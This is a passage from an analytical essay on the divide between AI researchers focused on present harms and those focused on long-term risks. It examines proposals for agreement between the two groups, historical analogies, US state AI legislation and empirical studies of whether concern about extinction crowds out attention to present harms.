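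In practice the two ideas can be hard to separate. Stix and Maas credit incompletely theorized agreement for the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights, whereas Gabriel used human rights to illustrate overlapping consensus. The philosopher Jacques Maritain recalled that the declaration's supporters said, "we agree about the rights but on condition that no one asks us why." But the declaration sets out general rights rather than settling particular cases. A rule that police may not use face recognition at protests is closer to what Sunstein had in mind than a principle that AI should respect privacy.

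### What divides the two groups

Stix and Maas made what they called a first attempt to map the sources of disagreement. Some are about evidence, including how likely a danger has to be before people should act, and whether we can learn anything about advanced systems from the failures of present ones. They also mentioned moral disagreements, but thought the most important differences for policy were practical.

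Stix and Maas doubted that later events would far outweigh the effects of near-term problems, partly because surveillance, automation and military AI would probably become more disruptive as the technology improved. Someone who doubts that today's policies will still be relevant if AI changes a great deal may prefer to wait. Stix and Maas offered no survey to support their belief that few people held this view firmly, and Ng's remark about Mars came close to it.

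In their account, an incompletely theorized agreement is appropriate under two conditions. The underlying disagreement must be intractable, either because nobody can settle it soon or because there isn't time to argue it through. There must also be an urgent practical problem that both groups want to address.

Much of the dispute still seems intractable, as the first condition requires. The Foundation for American Innovation's *How I Approach AI Policy* (2025) describes some people in AI policy who expect systems to do all human cognitive work soon, and others who think this impossible or refuse to take it seriously. Some parts of the disagreement are more tractable. Tests can't settle whether future generations matter as much as people alive now, but they can show whether an AI agent can do a day's programming, so people who doubted that in 2020 can change their minds.

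For the second condition, Stix and Maas argued that AI policy was young and flexible but would soon become harder to change as officials, companies and the public settled on ways of thinking about it. They worried that public quarrels would lead officials to treat AI experts as competing interest groups. They admitted that they were assuming both urgency and intractability, and that others might reject either assumption.

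### Policies that both groups might support

Stix and Maas suggested four areas for agreement. They did not spell out each group's reasons on military AI, so the reasons given below for that area are common ones from the wider debate.

| Policy area | Presentist reason | Futurist reason |
|---|---|---|
| Norms for publishing AI research | Criminals could use it, or people could spread misinformation with it | Open publication of advanced AI could be dangerous |
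| Military AI | Weapons may kill civilians by mistake | An arms race could make states careless about safety |
| Public discourse | Disinformation misleads people now | A society that can't agree on facts will handle later dangers badly |
| Personal autonomy | Companies and governments use hidden systems to steer people | One group or generation might impose its values permanently |

They also recommended joint research on how AI policy gets made and which measures work. Researchers could examine, for example, whether companies fix biased products after being named publicly, and whether codes of ethics change what programmers do.

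Military AI shows that agreement doesn't guarantee results. When Stix and Maas wrote, activists, lawyers and groups such as the Future of Life Institute, which works on extreme risks, had campaigned together for years. Governments began discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations in 2014, but by the end of 2025 they had no binding treaty. The campaigners had agreed on a measure but had no power over the states that wanted the weapons.

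The shared interest in autonomy is weaker than it looks. A law that makes a company explain how it ranks posts would help people who feel manipulated today, but it might do almost nothing to stop a future government from using AI to make its values permanent.

Stix and Maas expected such agreements to reduce public confusion, give officials one set of proposals, and produce rules that would stay useful whether or not AI advanced. They also hoped that people in different fields, such as health care and the military, would learn from each other's versions of the same problem. One law they mention, California's requirement that certain bots identify themselves, is an example of a rule that could stay useful. It applies to bots as they are now, and would become more useful if they became more persuasive.

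But officials who are given one set of proposals may conclude that the experts agree about much more than they do, and may feel misled when the experts disagree about the next bill.

### The historical cases

Stix and Maas used three earlier technologies to argue that cooperation among experts leads to better policy.

Stix and Maas used nanotechnology as a warning about division. In 2003 Eric Drexler, who had popularized the idea of machines that build things molecule by molecule, argued in print with the chemist Richard Smalley, who said such machines could not work. Stix and Maas cited scholars who thought media coverage had reduced the field to two irreconcilable sides, and saw a missed chance to press for responsible development.

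But two days after a chemistry magazine published the exchange, President George W. Bush signed a law authorizing about $3.7 billion for nanotechnology research over four years. The law also provided for research on the ethical and social effects and ordered a study of whether molecular self-assembly was feasible. A united field might have won stronger safeguards, but the quarrel didn't stop lawmakers from addressing the subject.

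The campaign against missile defense was one of the successes. After the Baruch Plan of 1946 failed to bring atomic energy under international control, a group of natural and social scientists organized against systems for shooting down nuclear missiles. They agreed on concrete goals, built relationships with officials and kept in touch with Soviet scientists. Stix and Maas credited them with preparing the way for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited such systems.

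These scientists are a poor example of an incompletely theorized agreement, because they shared a theory. They believed that if one country could stop incoming missiles, the other would build more missiles to get through. Other opponents lived near several American cities and protested in the late 1960s because the government planned to put nuclear-armed interceptors close to their homes. In March 1969 President Nixon moved the planned sites away from cities, which removed much of the residents' reason to object. That August the Senate split 50 to 50 on stopping the system, and the vice president broke the tie in the system's favor. The scientists lost that vote but got the treaty three years later, so Soviet interests and the cost of the system probably mattered too.

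The other success was the Asilomar conference. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues called for a voluntary pause on some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for experiments judged riskier. The National Institutes of Health, which funded much American research, issued similar guidelines in 1976.

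Fears about recombinant DNA went beyond laboratory accidents. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recalled worries about new plagues, changes to human evolution and irreversible damage to the environment. The Asilomar conference left out most of the wider questions. GMWatch, which campaigns against genetically modified food, cites the historian Charles Weiner's observation that the organizers dealt with "the means, not the ends," and excluded human genetic intervention and possible abuses of the research.

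*The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (Genetic Literacy Project, 2015) includes an account by one of the four non-scientists at the meeting. Twenty-five years after the conference, he brought back many of its leaders, along with historians, officials and ethicists. Their consensus was that the conference had worked only because the organizers deliberately kept to questions of safety.

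Berg had already experienced a wider discussion at a summer school in Sicily in 1971. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, recounts that about 80 people there argued until midnight over the ethics of Berg's planned experiments. Berg wanted to discuss health hazards but hardly got a chance to speak. Cobb also notes that Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who campaigned against biological weapons, was not at Asilomar and could have improved the discussion of that threat. Public interest groups did not take part either, according to InsideHook's *Revisiting the Conference That Shaped Genetic Engineering*.

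The organizers of Asilomar set aside every reason for rules except safety, so the conference did not bring together people who wanted the same rules for different reasons. The equivalent for AI would be a conference on whether models could help terrorists make weapons, with sentencing software and jobs left off the agenda. Futurists might be pleased with the result, but presentists would have little reason to call it common ground.

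The scientists may also have agreed because they feared something worse. The non-scientist who organized the reunion had attended in 1975 to warn them how severely society would punish them if a dangerous organism escaped. Stix and Maas cite Katja Grace's case study of the conference, in which she considered legal liability, future legislation and commercial involvement. South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025) gives money and politics a bigger role than the scientists' agreement.

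People soon raised the excluded questions again. Legislators tried to control the research, while activists and even some scientists wanted to ban it, according to Distillations, a magazine about the history of science. The geneticist James Watson called the original pause "a silly emotional response." Participants at a fiftieth-anniversary meeting in 2025 debated biological warfare, according to *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* in the Los Angeles Review of Books.

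Stix and Maas were cautious about the cases, saying only that nanotechnology had "arguably" suffered from division. But we can't tell from three chosen examples whether unity produces good policy or whether experts unite more easily on problems that are easier to solve. We would also need cases in which united experts failed, and the Baruch Plan may be one. Many atomic scientists supported international control in 1946, but the American and Soviet governments could not agree on it.

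### The limits that Stix and Maas conceded

Stix and Maas warned that incompletely theorized agreements could be brittle. People who skip discussing their reasons may not know where their agreement ends. Suppose presentists and futurists both ask companies not to publish the weights of a model that can write malicious software. Presentists then want the weights of a newer model released so that independent researchers can check it for bias, and futurists object. Neither group has broken the agreement, because they never discussed how far it went.

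A quick agreement can also end a useful argument too early. Both groups might support a rule that chatbots must identify themselves, when a longer debate would have persuaded them to ban some chatbots. Stix and Maas therefore described these agreements as a stopgap and thought deeper debate would still be necessary. The philosopher Amy Berg (2019), in *Incomplete Ideal Theory*, was more hopeful about their long-term use. She argued that political philosophers can use such agreements to make progress over time if they stop trying to describe a complete ideal. This would suit AI policy if each agreement made the next one easier, but a group that feels cheated by one agreement may refuse to make another.

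Stix and Maas also worried that people would agree only on vague principles. A principle such as "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development" commits nobody to anything, unlike a certification scheme with named safety tests. They thought a vague agreement would be the worst outcome, because people would stop discussing their differences without getting a policy in return. They advised keeping agreements close to concrete measures. Such measures are harder to agree on, because people can see who has to pay for them.

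### Blocking a ban on state AI laws

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI. In the Senate, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, made the ban a condition for receiving certain federal broadband money.

People on both sides of the AI dispute opposed the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which concentrates on present harms, spoke against it at a House hearing and defended state laws as protection against harms already under way. Dario Amodei, who worried mainly about much more powerful AI, wrote in the New York Times that the ban was "far too blunt an instrument" for such a fast-changing technology. He wanted a national standard requiring AI companies to disclose how they test for dangers.

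Many other opponents had no stake in that dispute. Forty state attorneys general, from both parties, defended laws against fake sexual images and deceptive election material. Seventeen Republican governors objected that Washington was taking away their states' authority. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, wanted to protect children and her state's musicians, whose voices AI can imitate.

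At the end of June, Cruz offered Blackburn a compromise that would have shortened the ban to five years and exempted some laws on child safety and on people's voices and images. This could have split the coalition, just as moving the missile sites had separated city residents from the scientists. Blackburn accepted the compromise but withdrew her support a day later, after critics said the exemptions were too weak. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

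The vote was a clear success for people who agreed on one measure for different reasons. But the margin exaggerates the opposition, since Cruz voted with the majority once he had lost. Republican senators also probably paid more attention to the governors than to AI Now or Amodei. The coalition only had to stop something, so its members didn't need to agree on what states should regulate or give up a law they wanted. The vote didn't permanently settle the matter, because in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

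### The split over California's SB 1047

Supporters of SB 1047 had a harder task, because they wanted to impose new duties on companies. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. The final version covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut the models down, hire outside auditors every year and report serious incidents. The state attorney general could have sued developers that broke these rules. The bill aimed to prevent harms such as weapons that cause mass casualties and cyberattacks that do at least $500 million of damage.

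The bill's sponsors did not all have the same concerns. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety feared catastrophes from advanced AI. Economic Security California Action, an economic justice group, worried about the power of large technology companies, and the bill addressed this worry by proposing a public computing service for researchers and small companies. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Russell, prominent computer scientists concerned about extreme risks, supported the bill, as did the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women.

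Others wanted AI regulated but opposed this bill. Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley in Congress, complained that it concentrated on hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored demonstrable ones such as discrimination, misinformation and lost jobs. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li objected that it did not address bias or deepfakes and would hurt universities and small companies that depend on openly published models. Ng said lawmakers should regulate applications of AI, not the underlying technology. OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed the bill.

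The legislature passed the bill in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He wrote that rules for only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether people used a system for critical decisions or in high-risk settings, which resembled the presentist objection. He had signed 17 other AI bills in the month before, several on deepfakes. But we can't tell how much that objection influenced his veto compared with the companies' warnings about the state's economy.

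The bill would have required much more of developers than the 2025 coalition required of anyone, and it offered little to people worried about discrimination. They had their own bill that summer, AB 2930, which would have made companies test automated decision tools for bias. Lawmakers narrowed it to employment, and its author dropped it at the end of the session. The two groups could have tried to pass both bills together, which would have given each group a reason to support the other's bill but would also have united the opponents of both.

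Wiener returned with a milder bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. It requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It leaves out the annual audits and the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. Several leading companies already published safety plans, so that requirement added little for them. According to AEI's *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance*, Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of AI models in 2026. The ban that the Senate rejected in 2025 could have prevented Illinois from enforcing that requirement.

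## Whether concern for one set of risks crowds out the other

Crawford complained in 2016 that talk of superintelligence was a distraction. The bridging papers reply that the quarrel wastes effort and that concern for one set of issues can support concern for the other. These are factual claims that people can check.

Both claims became more important in 2023. In March, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the largest language models. In May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement, signed by leading AI scientists and company heads, that called for making the reduction of extinction risk from AI a global priority. The *Nature* editorial that Price answered came out a few weeks later. The academic paper *AI and the falling sky* argued that existential risk gets headlines and so diverts attention from harms already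 occurring.

### What each side has to show

Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* gave one of the few explanations of how the distraction might work. People and institutions have limited attention and take cues from each other about where to direct it, so if enough prominent people talk about extinction, others will too. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh could have agreed with another of the essay's arguments, that work on present problems such as military misuse of AI would help prevent longer-term disasters, since a flawed system connected to nuclear weapons could kill millions without being very intelligent.

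Limited attention doesn't prove that concern about extinction crowds out concern about present harms, because the attention extinction receives may come from other topics. Suppose a newspaper prints 100 articles on AI risks in one year, 5 on extinction and 95 on present harms. The next year it prints 300, with 45 on extinction and 255 on present harms. The share on present harms has fallen from 95 to 85 percent, but the number of articles on them has more than doubled. The extra 200 articles have replaced coverage of subjects other than AI risks.

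*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into a series of causal claims and finds each one doubtful. In one version, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, which then draw attention away from present harms. But ChatGPT may have caused the investment, which may in turn have caused the worry about extinction. Even if the talk did increase investment, it wouldn't follow that anyone paid less attention to present harms.

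The bridging papers' claim also needs evidence. If concern for one set of issues supports concern for the other, people who start to worry about extinction should become more worried about bias or privacy, or at least more willing to act on them. Nobody has measured how much effort is wasted on the quarrel between the near-term and long-term camps.

Whether concern for one set of risks crowds out the other may also depend on whether they compete for the public's attention, researchers' time, money or space on policymakers' agendas. A voter can worry about both at once more easily than a committee can find time for hearings on both.

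### The public

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the charge directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, with three online experiments on 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 participants in the United States. The second, in May, had 1,500 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom. The third, in June, had 4,800 in the United States. Participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and the samples were balanced for ideology and gender.

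Hoes and Gilardi assigned people to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts, one group on AI's existential risks, one on its immediate risks and one on its benefits. The fourth read nothing. The headlines came from real news stories that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times, so that only the topic would differ between the three reading groups.

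Participants then rated statements about possible effects of AI. Depending on the study, they rated how capable AI was of causing each effect, how likely the effect was within ten years, and how significant it would be. The table gives the change in average rating among people who read the existential headlines, compared with people who read none.

| What people rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
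|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1 to 5) | +0.28 (significant) | | +0.25 (significant) |
| The same (1 to 10) | | | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks (1 to 5) | +0.18 (significant) | | +0.12 |
| The same (1 to 10) | | | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks (1 to 10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate risks (1 to 10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

"Significant" here means that the result passed the usual 5 percent test after a correction for the number of tests. Without that correction, three or four of the 69 hypotheses that Hoes and Gilardi registered in advance would be expected to pass by luck alone.

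The headlines about extinction made people somewhat more worried about extinction, with no consistent sign that they made people less worried about present harms. The only result suggesting distraction is the fall of 0.42 in the second study, which narrowly missed the corrected threshold. The third study, which was larger, found a small change in the other direction. People in every group of that study also thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

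The first study slightly supports the bridging papers, because reading about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing immediate harm too. But that effect was smaller in the third study and was not statistically significant after the correction.

The experiments can't show the effect of months of coverage, because participants read for only a few minutes. By 2024 most participants, including those in the group that read nothing, had probably already seen stories about AI and extinction, so the experiments measured the effect of five more headlines. The rating scales also let people give every risk a high score, but attention is limited, and someone who rates bias at 9 out of 10 may still never read an article about it.

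Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. Some readers overstated the result. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, said that Hoes had checked the claim about distraction and that it "simply is not true". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

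Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy groups, reported that messages about extinction from AI had not led to sustained public action, and that people become more concerned when they hear about AI's effects on jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, talk of extinction draws little public attention away from present harms, and futurists who want public support have a practical reason to discuss those harms.

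### The news

Present harms dominated coverage of AI risks even when extinction was most in the news. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, studied English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model to pick out 16,312 articles that described negative effects of AI and to sort the effects into six categories. Societal risks, such as lost jobs and political deception, appeared in 50.6 percent of these articles, and legal and rights-related risks, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, in 32.9 percent. Existential risks appeared in 7.2 percent, and environmental risks, the least common category, in 1.9 percent.

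These figures come from only about a quarter of the articles Allaham and colleagues selected, because paywalls and missing pages kept them from reading the rest. The model also often put effects in different categories than human readers did. The researchers combined all the months, so their totals can't show whether coverage of discrimination fell when coverage of extinction rose.

A smaller study, *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024), followed the change over time in opinion articles about AI from leading Swedish newspapers, from 2000 to October 2023. Three researchers read the 74 articles and found 31 that mainly argued about a short-term risk, 11 that mainly argued about a long-term one, and 32 that did not argue about risk. Articles about both kinds of risk became more common after the release of ChatGPT, but those about short-term risks increased more.

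One pair of articles suggests that writing about extinction might even prompt writing about present harms. In February 2023 *Göteborgs-Posten* printed a piece about extinction that accused leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette. Six days later it printed another, co-written by a member of the research team, whose title means "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems". The second piece may have been a reply to the first, but even if it was, one exchange in one newspaper is only an illustration, and 74 articles from one country are too few to tell us much about the news elsewhere.

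*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compared the language of news stories before and after ChatGPT's release. Language about danger rose from 1.76 to 2.19 percent of the total, and words of warning became up to three times as common. But more of the later stories mentioned "AI risks" or "AI dangers" without specifying which ones, so the increase can't be divided between near-term and long-term risks.

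Each of the three studies either uses the release of ChatGPT as its turning point or has no turning point. Comparing coverage of bias, privacy or jobs just before and just after the extinction statement of May 2023 would be a better test, but no study seems to have done this. For now, the evidence on news coverage counts against a large distraction effect but can't rule out a small one.

### AI researchers

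In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) found that very few AI researchers name long-term risks as their main worry. We might expect more to do so if those risks had taken over the field. In June and July 2024, the team emailed 99,516 people who had recently posted AI papers online, and analyzed 4,260 replies. The reported response rate of 7.6 percent matches the 7,595 people who started the survey. The 5,318 who finished it were about 5.3 percent of those invited.

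Survey respondents answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words. The researchers assigned each of 3,718 answers to up to three of 51 categories. The table shows some of the results.

| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Privacy | 4.0% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
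| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |

O'Donovan and colleagues present the figure for existential risk as a corrective to the focus on speculative dangers. This is a fair point about public debate, but bias, the presentists' best-known cause, scored only about one point higher in the same table. Adding the related answers on alignment and control and on advanced AI would raise the figure for existential risk to at most 9.4 percent, since some answers may have fallen into more than one of these categories.

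The question also doesn't record second choices. Someone in the poll that Scientific American covered could have put the chance of extinction at 5 percent and still named misinformation as their main worry, because they see it every day. O'Donovan and colleagues criticized the earlier poll for asking researchers for predictions and for coming from an organization concerned with existential risk. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, told Scientific American that its organizers had not recruited from the main AI ethics conferences. She was invited but did not take part.

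A closed question in the 2024 survey let respondents choose several possible harms from a list. According to Tech Brew (2025), which covered an earlier report on the survey, *Visions, values, voices* (2025), 77 percent chose misinformation, 65 percent the use of personal data without consent, and 59 percent cybercrime. So most researchers can share a worry even if fewer than one in ten put it first.

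The most useful result for the bridging papers is that researchers who thought AGI was inevitable were more likely to name privacy as their main worry (5 percent versus 2 percent), and also more likely to name existential risk or alignment (5 percent versus 1 percent). About half of the researchers thought AGI was inevitable and a quarter disagreed. If belief in AGI made people forget about present harms, we would expect believers to name privacy less often. But these percentages are small, and the believers may differ from the others in the kind of work they do.

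Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, reported something closer to two camps among the experts he surveyed. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and got 111 responses (about 10 percent). Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale. Those who thought future AI would be a tool without goals of its own also tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that we could always switch off a system that behaved badly. Field called this view "AI as a controllable tool" and contrasted it with the view of AI as an "uncontrollable agent".

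Beliefs can be correlated without dividing people into two groups. Field's respondents often agreed with statements from both sides. Seventy-seven percent said that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 42 percent said that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about. The two figures add up to 119 percent, so if everyone answered both questions, at least 19 percent agreed with both statements.

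None of the nine statements in Field's survey mentioned bias, privacy or jobs, so it can't show whether people who fear catastrophe care less about present harms. His sample was also small, and most of the safety researchers in it came from a single fellowship program at Cambridge, in which he took part. Neither survey gives much evidence that the field is divided into presentists and futurists, and in the larger one the answers were spread over dozens of worries, with few for each.

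Both surveys also measured opinions, while the charge of distraction is partly about how researchers use their time. Someone working on controlling AGI is not working on sentencing software, but might otherwise have worked on chess programs or left the field. Finding out would require following researchers' careers and asking what those who moved into long-term safety had given up. No such study seems to exist, so Krakovna's view that the two kinds of work hardly compete is still a plausible guess.

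### Money

A few grants from 2023 suggest that organizations concerned with present harms could still raise money after the extinction statement. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, about $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, raising the yearly amount from about $114,000 to $443,000. Ford's support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. That November, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI and the public interest.

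These examples make a collapse in funding unlikely, but they are a handful of grants, and foundations may take months to change their plans. They also don't show how much the same groups would have received if nobody had talked about extinction. A comparison of total spending on the two kinds of work before and after the 2023 statements would be better evidence, but no one appears to have published one.

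Whether near-term and long-term AI work compete for money also depends on where donors would otherwise have given it. A foundation devoted to civil rights is unlikely to start paying for research on controlling AGI. A donor who cares most about human extinction, and who loses interest in AI, is more likely to turn to pandemics or nuclear war than to sentencing software. In that case long-term AI work competes mainly with work on other catastrophes, and Noema's critics worried that AI would draw attention from those too. The two kinds of AI work are more likely to compete for government research budgets, since one agency may have to choose between them.

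### Policymakers

The claim that one set of risks distracts from the other is most plausible for policymakers' agendas, because time at a meeting is fixed. In November 2023 the British government held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Of the four discussions of risk on the first day, three were about misuse of the most advanced models, sudden leaps in their abilities, and loss of control. The fourth covered harms to democracy, rights and fairness. The government said it did not mean to play these harms down, and that other international bodies and national governments were already dealing with them. That division of labor is reasonable if those bodies do the work, but it left less time at the summit to discuss problems such as biased software with ministers.

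Unlike a two-day meeting, a law or executive order can be made longer to cover more risks. A few days before the summit, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government and told agencies to act on discrimination, privacy and the treatment of workers. President Trump revoked the whole order in January 2025. The EU similarly added a chapter on general-purpose models to its AI Act and kept the act's rules on hiring software.

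In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047 but not the bias bill, AB 2930. That looks more like a case of crowding out, but the timing doesn't show that one bill kept the other from passing, and SB 1047 never became law either.

Some politicians had accepted the critics' warning by then. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the British House of Lords called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, such as cyberattacks and disinformation. Its committee still thought catastrophic risks could not be ruled out. None of the opinion articles by Swedish politicians that Bruinsma and colleagues collected was about a long-term risk.

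A proper test would count the hearings, bills and officials' time given to each kind of risk for some years before and after the May 2023 statement, and compare AI with a technology that had no such statement. No one seems to have done this. The examples fit the bridging papers' view where lawmakers could add new provisions to old ones, and the critics' view where they had a fixed number of hours to fill. All of them predate the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which gave legislators a much more concrete reason to spend time on advanced systems.

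## The objection that the two sides disagree about power rather than time

Many critics would object to worry about extinction even if it took no attention away from bias. They think the people who warn about powerful AI are too close to the companies that build it, and that the people AI already harms have too little say. On this view, the two sides disagree about who causes harm, who profits, who pays for research and whose knowledge counts. Clearer definitions of "near-term" and "long-term" would not settle these disagreements.

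A company that sells face-search software to police forces and a man arrested because of a false match could agree about how capable the software is and how long its effects will last. They would put it at the same point on Prunkl and Whittlestone's plot, but would still disagree about whether the police should have it and who should decide.

### What the critics claim

These critics make different claims that require different evidence, though people often quote them as if they made the same argument.

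After the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in a March 2023 letter, DAIR (2023), Timnit Gebru's research institute, published a reply by Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. They were known for a 2021 paper on language models nicknamed "Stochastic Parrots". They mainly argued that people and companies are responsible for the harm AI causes, and that talk of "powerful digital minds" shifts the blame from the builders to the machines. They complained that the letter ignored the exploitation of workers, the taking of data for the profit of a few companies, and the concentration of power. They also argued that regulation could change the race to build ever larger models, because the race was a series of decisions made for profit.

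They agreed with the letter that unelected technology leaders should not make such decisions. But they didn't want to leave the decisions to academics either, since most of the academics benefiting from the boom depended on Silicon Valley for money. They wanted the people affected to have a say, such as immigrants facing automated border controls, artists whose work companies had taken, and workers traumatized by filtering what models produce.

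Gebru and Torres went much further in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). TESCREAL is an acronym for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism (which tries to do the most good with limited resources) and longtermism (which gives great weight to the far future). The paper argued that the thinking behind much of the drive to build AGI descends from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, and that the eugenicists' racism, ableism and other prejudices are still widespread among people trying to build it. It also argued that the resulting systems harm marginalized groups and centralize power, while the language of "safety" helps developers avoid accountability.

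An idea can have prejudiced origins and still be true, so this history doesn't settle whether AGI would be dangerous. Finding out whether those prejudices are widespread today would take evidence about what AI developers believe. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren’t binary — they’re plural*, point out that the critics themselves recognize that nobody knows how widely developers share these ideologies.

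Gebru and Torres's practical advice doesn't depend on the history. They urged researchers to work on defined tasks for which they can develop safety protocols. Engineers can test a program that reads chest scans on scans doctors have already diagnosed, but nobody can write a complete test for a system meant to do everything. Futurists who want to stop work on AGI could accept this advice, even though they fear extinction and Gebru and Torres fear a concentration of power.

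In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), an editorial in *Science*, Lazar and Nelson noted that big AI companies were said to be investing heavily in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from current products. The British government had just put £100 million into a taskforce on advanced models. Lazar and Nelson thought the technical research that dominated the field could not answer the most important questions. They wanted a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies an AI system together with the people and institutions around it. For example, an engineer might ask whether Uber's test car could detect a pedestrian. A sociotechnical researcher would also ask why managers so rarely checked on the operators.

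Lazar and Nelson wanted to limit both "current and potential dangers", so they did not object to thinking about the future. Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, helped organize a meeting that November between safety researchers and researchers on fairness and accountability, described in Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024). He was trying to bring the two groups together, on the condition that safety research take incentives and power relations seriously.

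In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied whose knowledge counts. They described people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk as one "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. They examined four of its activities: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. In their introduction, they imagine a computer science student who joins a club, reads *Superintelligence*, takes a job at an AI company and spends her evenings on the community's forums. She then realizes that this community increasingly shapes how companies, universities, journalists and officials think about AI.

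Any successful field trains its own recruits, and climate scientists could be described the same way. The criticism is still useful as a warning against counting the same evidence twice. If a foundation funds a forecast, the researcher who cites it and the adviser who explains it to a senator, the senator may mistake one source for three independent ones. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes a related criticism, that researchers worried about existential risk avoided the drawbacks of universities by building their own institutions, but may have lost some of the strengths too.

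*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the German organization AlgorithmWatch (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), reports that Open Philanthropy directed $336 million to AI safety research. A fellowship that Open Philanthropy paid for placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. This shows that the funder had access, but not that Heinrich acted differently because of it. The foundations that pay for work on present harms presumably want influence as well.

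Dependence on industry is a problem for fairness researchers too. According to *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Tech Policy Press, 2024), the editors of the journal issue that included both Ahmed's paper and Gebru and Torres's argued that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what computer scientists can publish in mainstream venues. A researcher who uses a company's money and data to measure bias may find it just as hard to criticize that company as one who works on controlling AGI.

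None of these critics says that time is irrelevant. The DAIR statement calls present harms real and future ones hypothetical, so its objection is also about certainty and timing. Power is a further disagreement, and the bridging papers could still be right about the others.

### What the bridging papers say about power

Most of the bridging papers mention power, money or justice, but they differ in how they explain the split between the two groups.

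| Paper | Power, money or justice | Explanation of the split |
|---|---|---|
| Baum (2018) | Inequality and racial bias; little on profit | Different motives and values |
| Krakovna (2018) | Competition for resources | Fear of a trade-off that she thinks is small |
| Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) | Little on who profits | A failure to see connections |
| Parson and colleagues (2019) | The companies and governments that shape AI | Mostly differences between academic disciplines |
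| Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) | Lasting injustice; duties to the worst-off | Confusing terms, and different values and beliefs |
| Gabriel (2020) | Whose values AI follows; effects on the worst-off | Not his subject |
| Baum (2020) | Profit, and companies that might pay for doubt about dangers | Different views of what makes AI important |
| Stix and Maas (2021) | Hidden control by companies and governments | Differences over evidence, values and policy |

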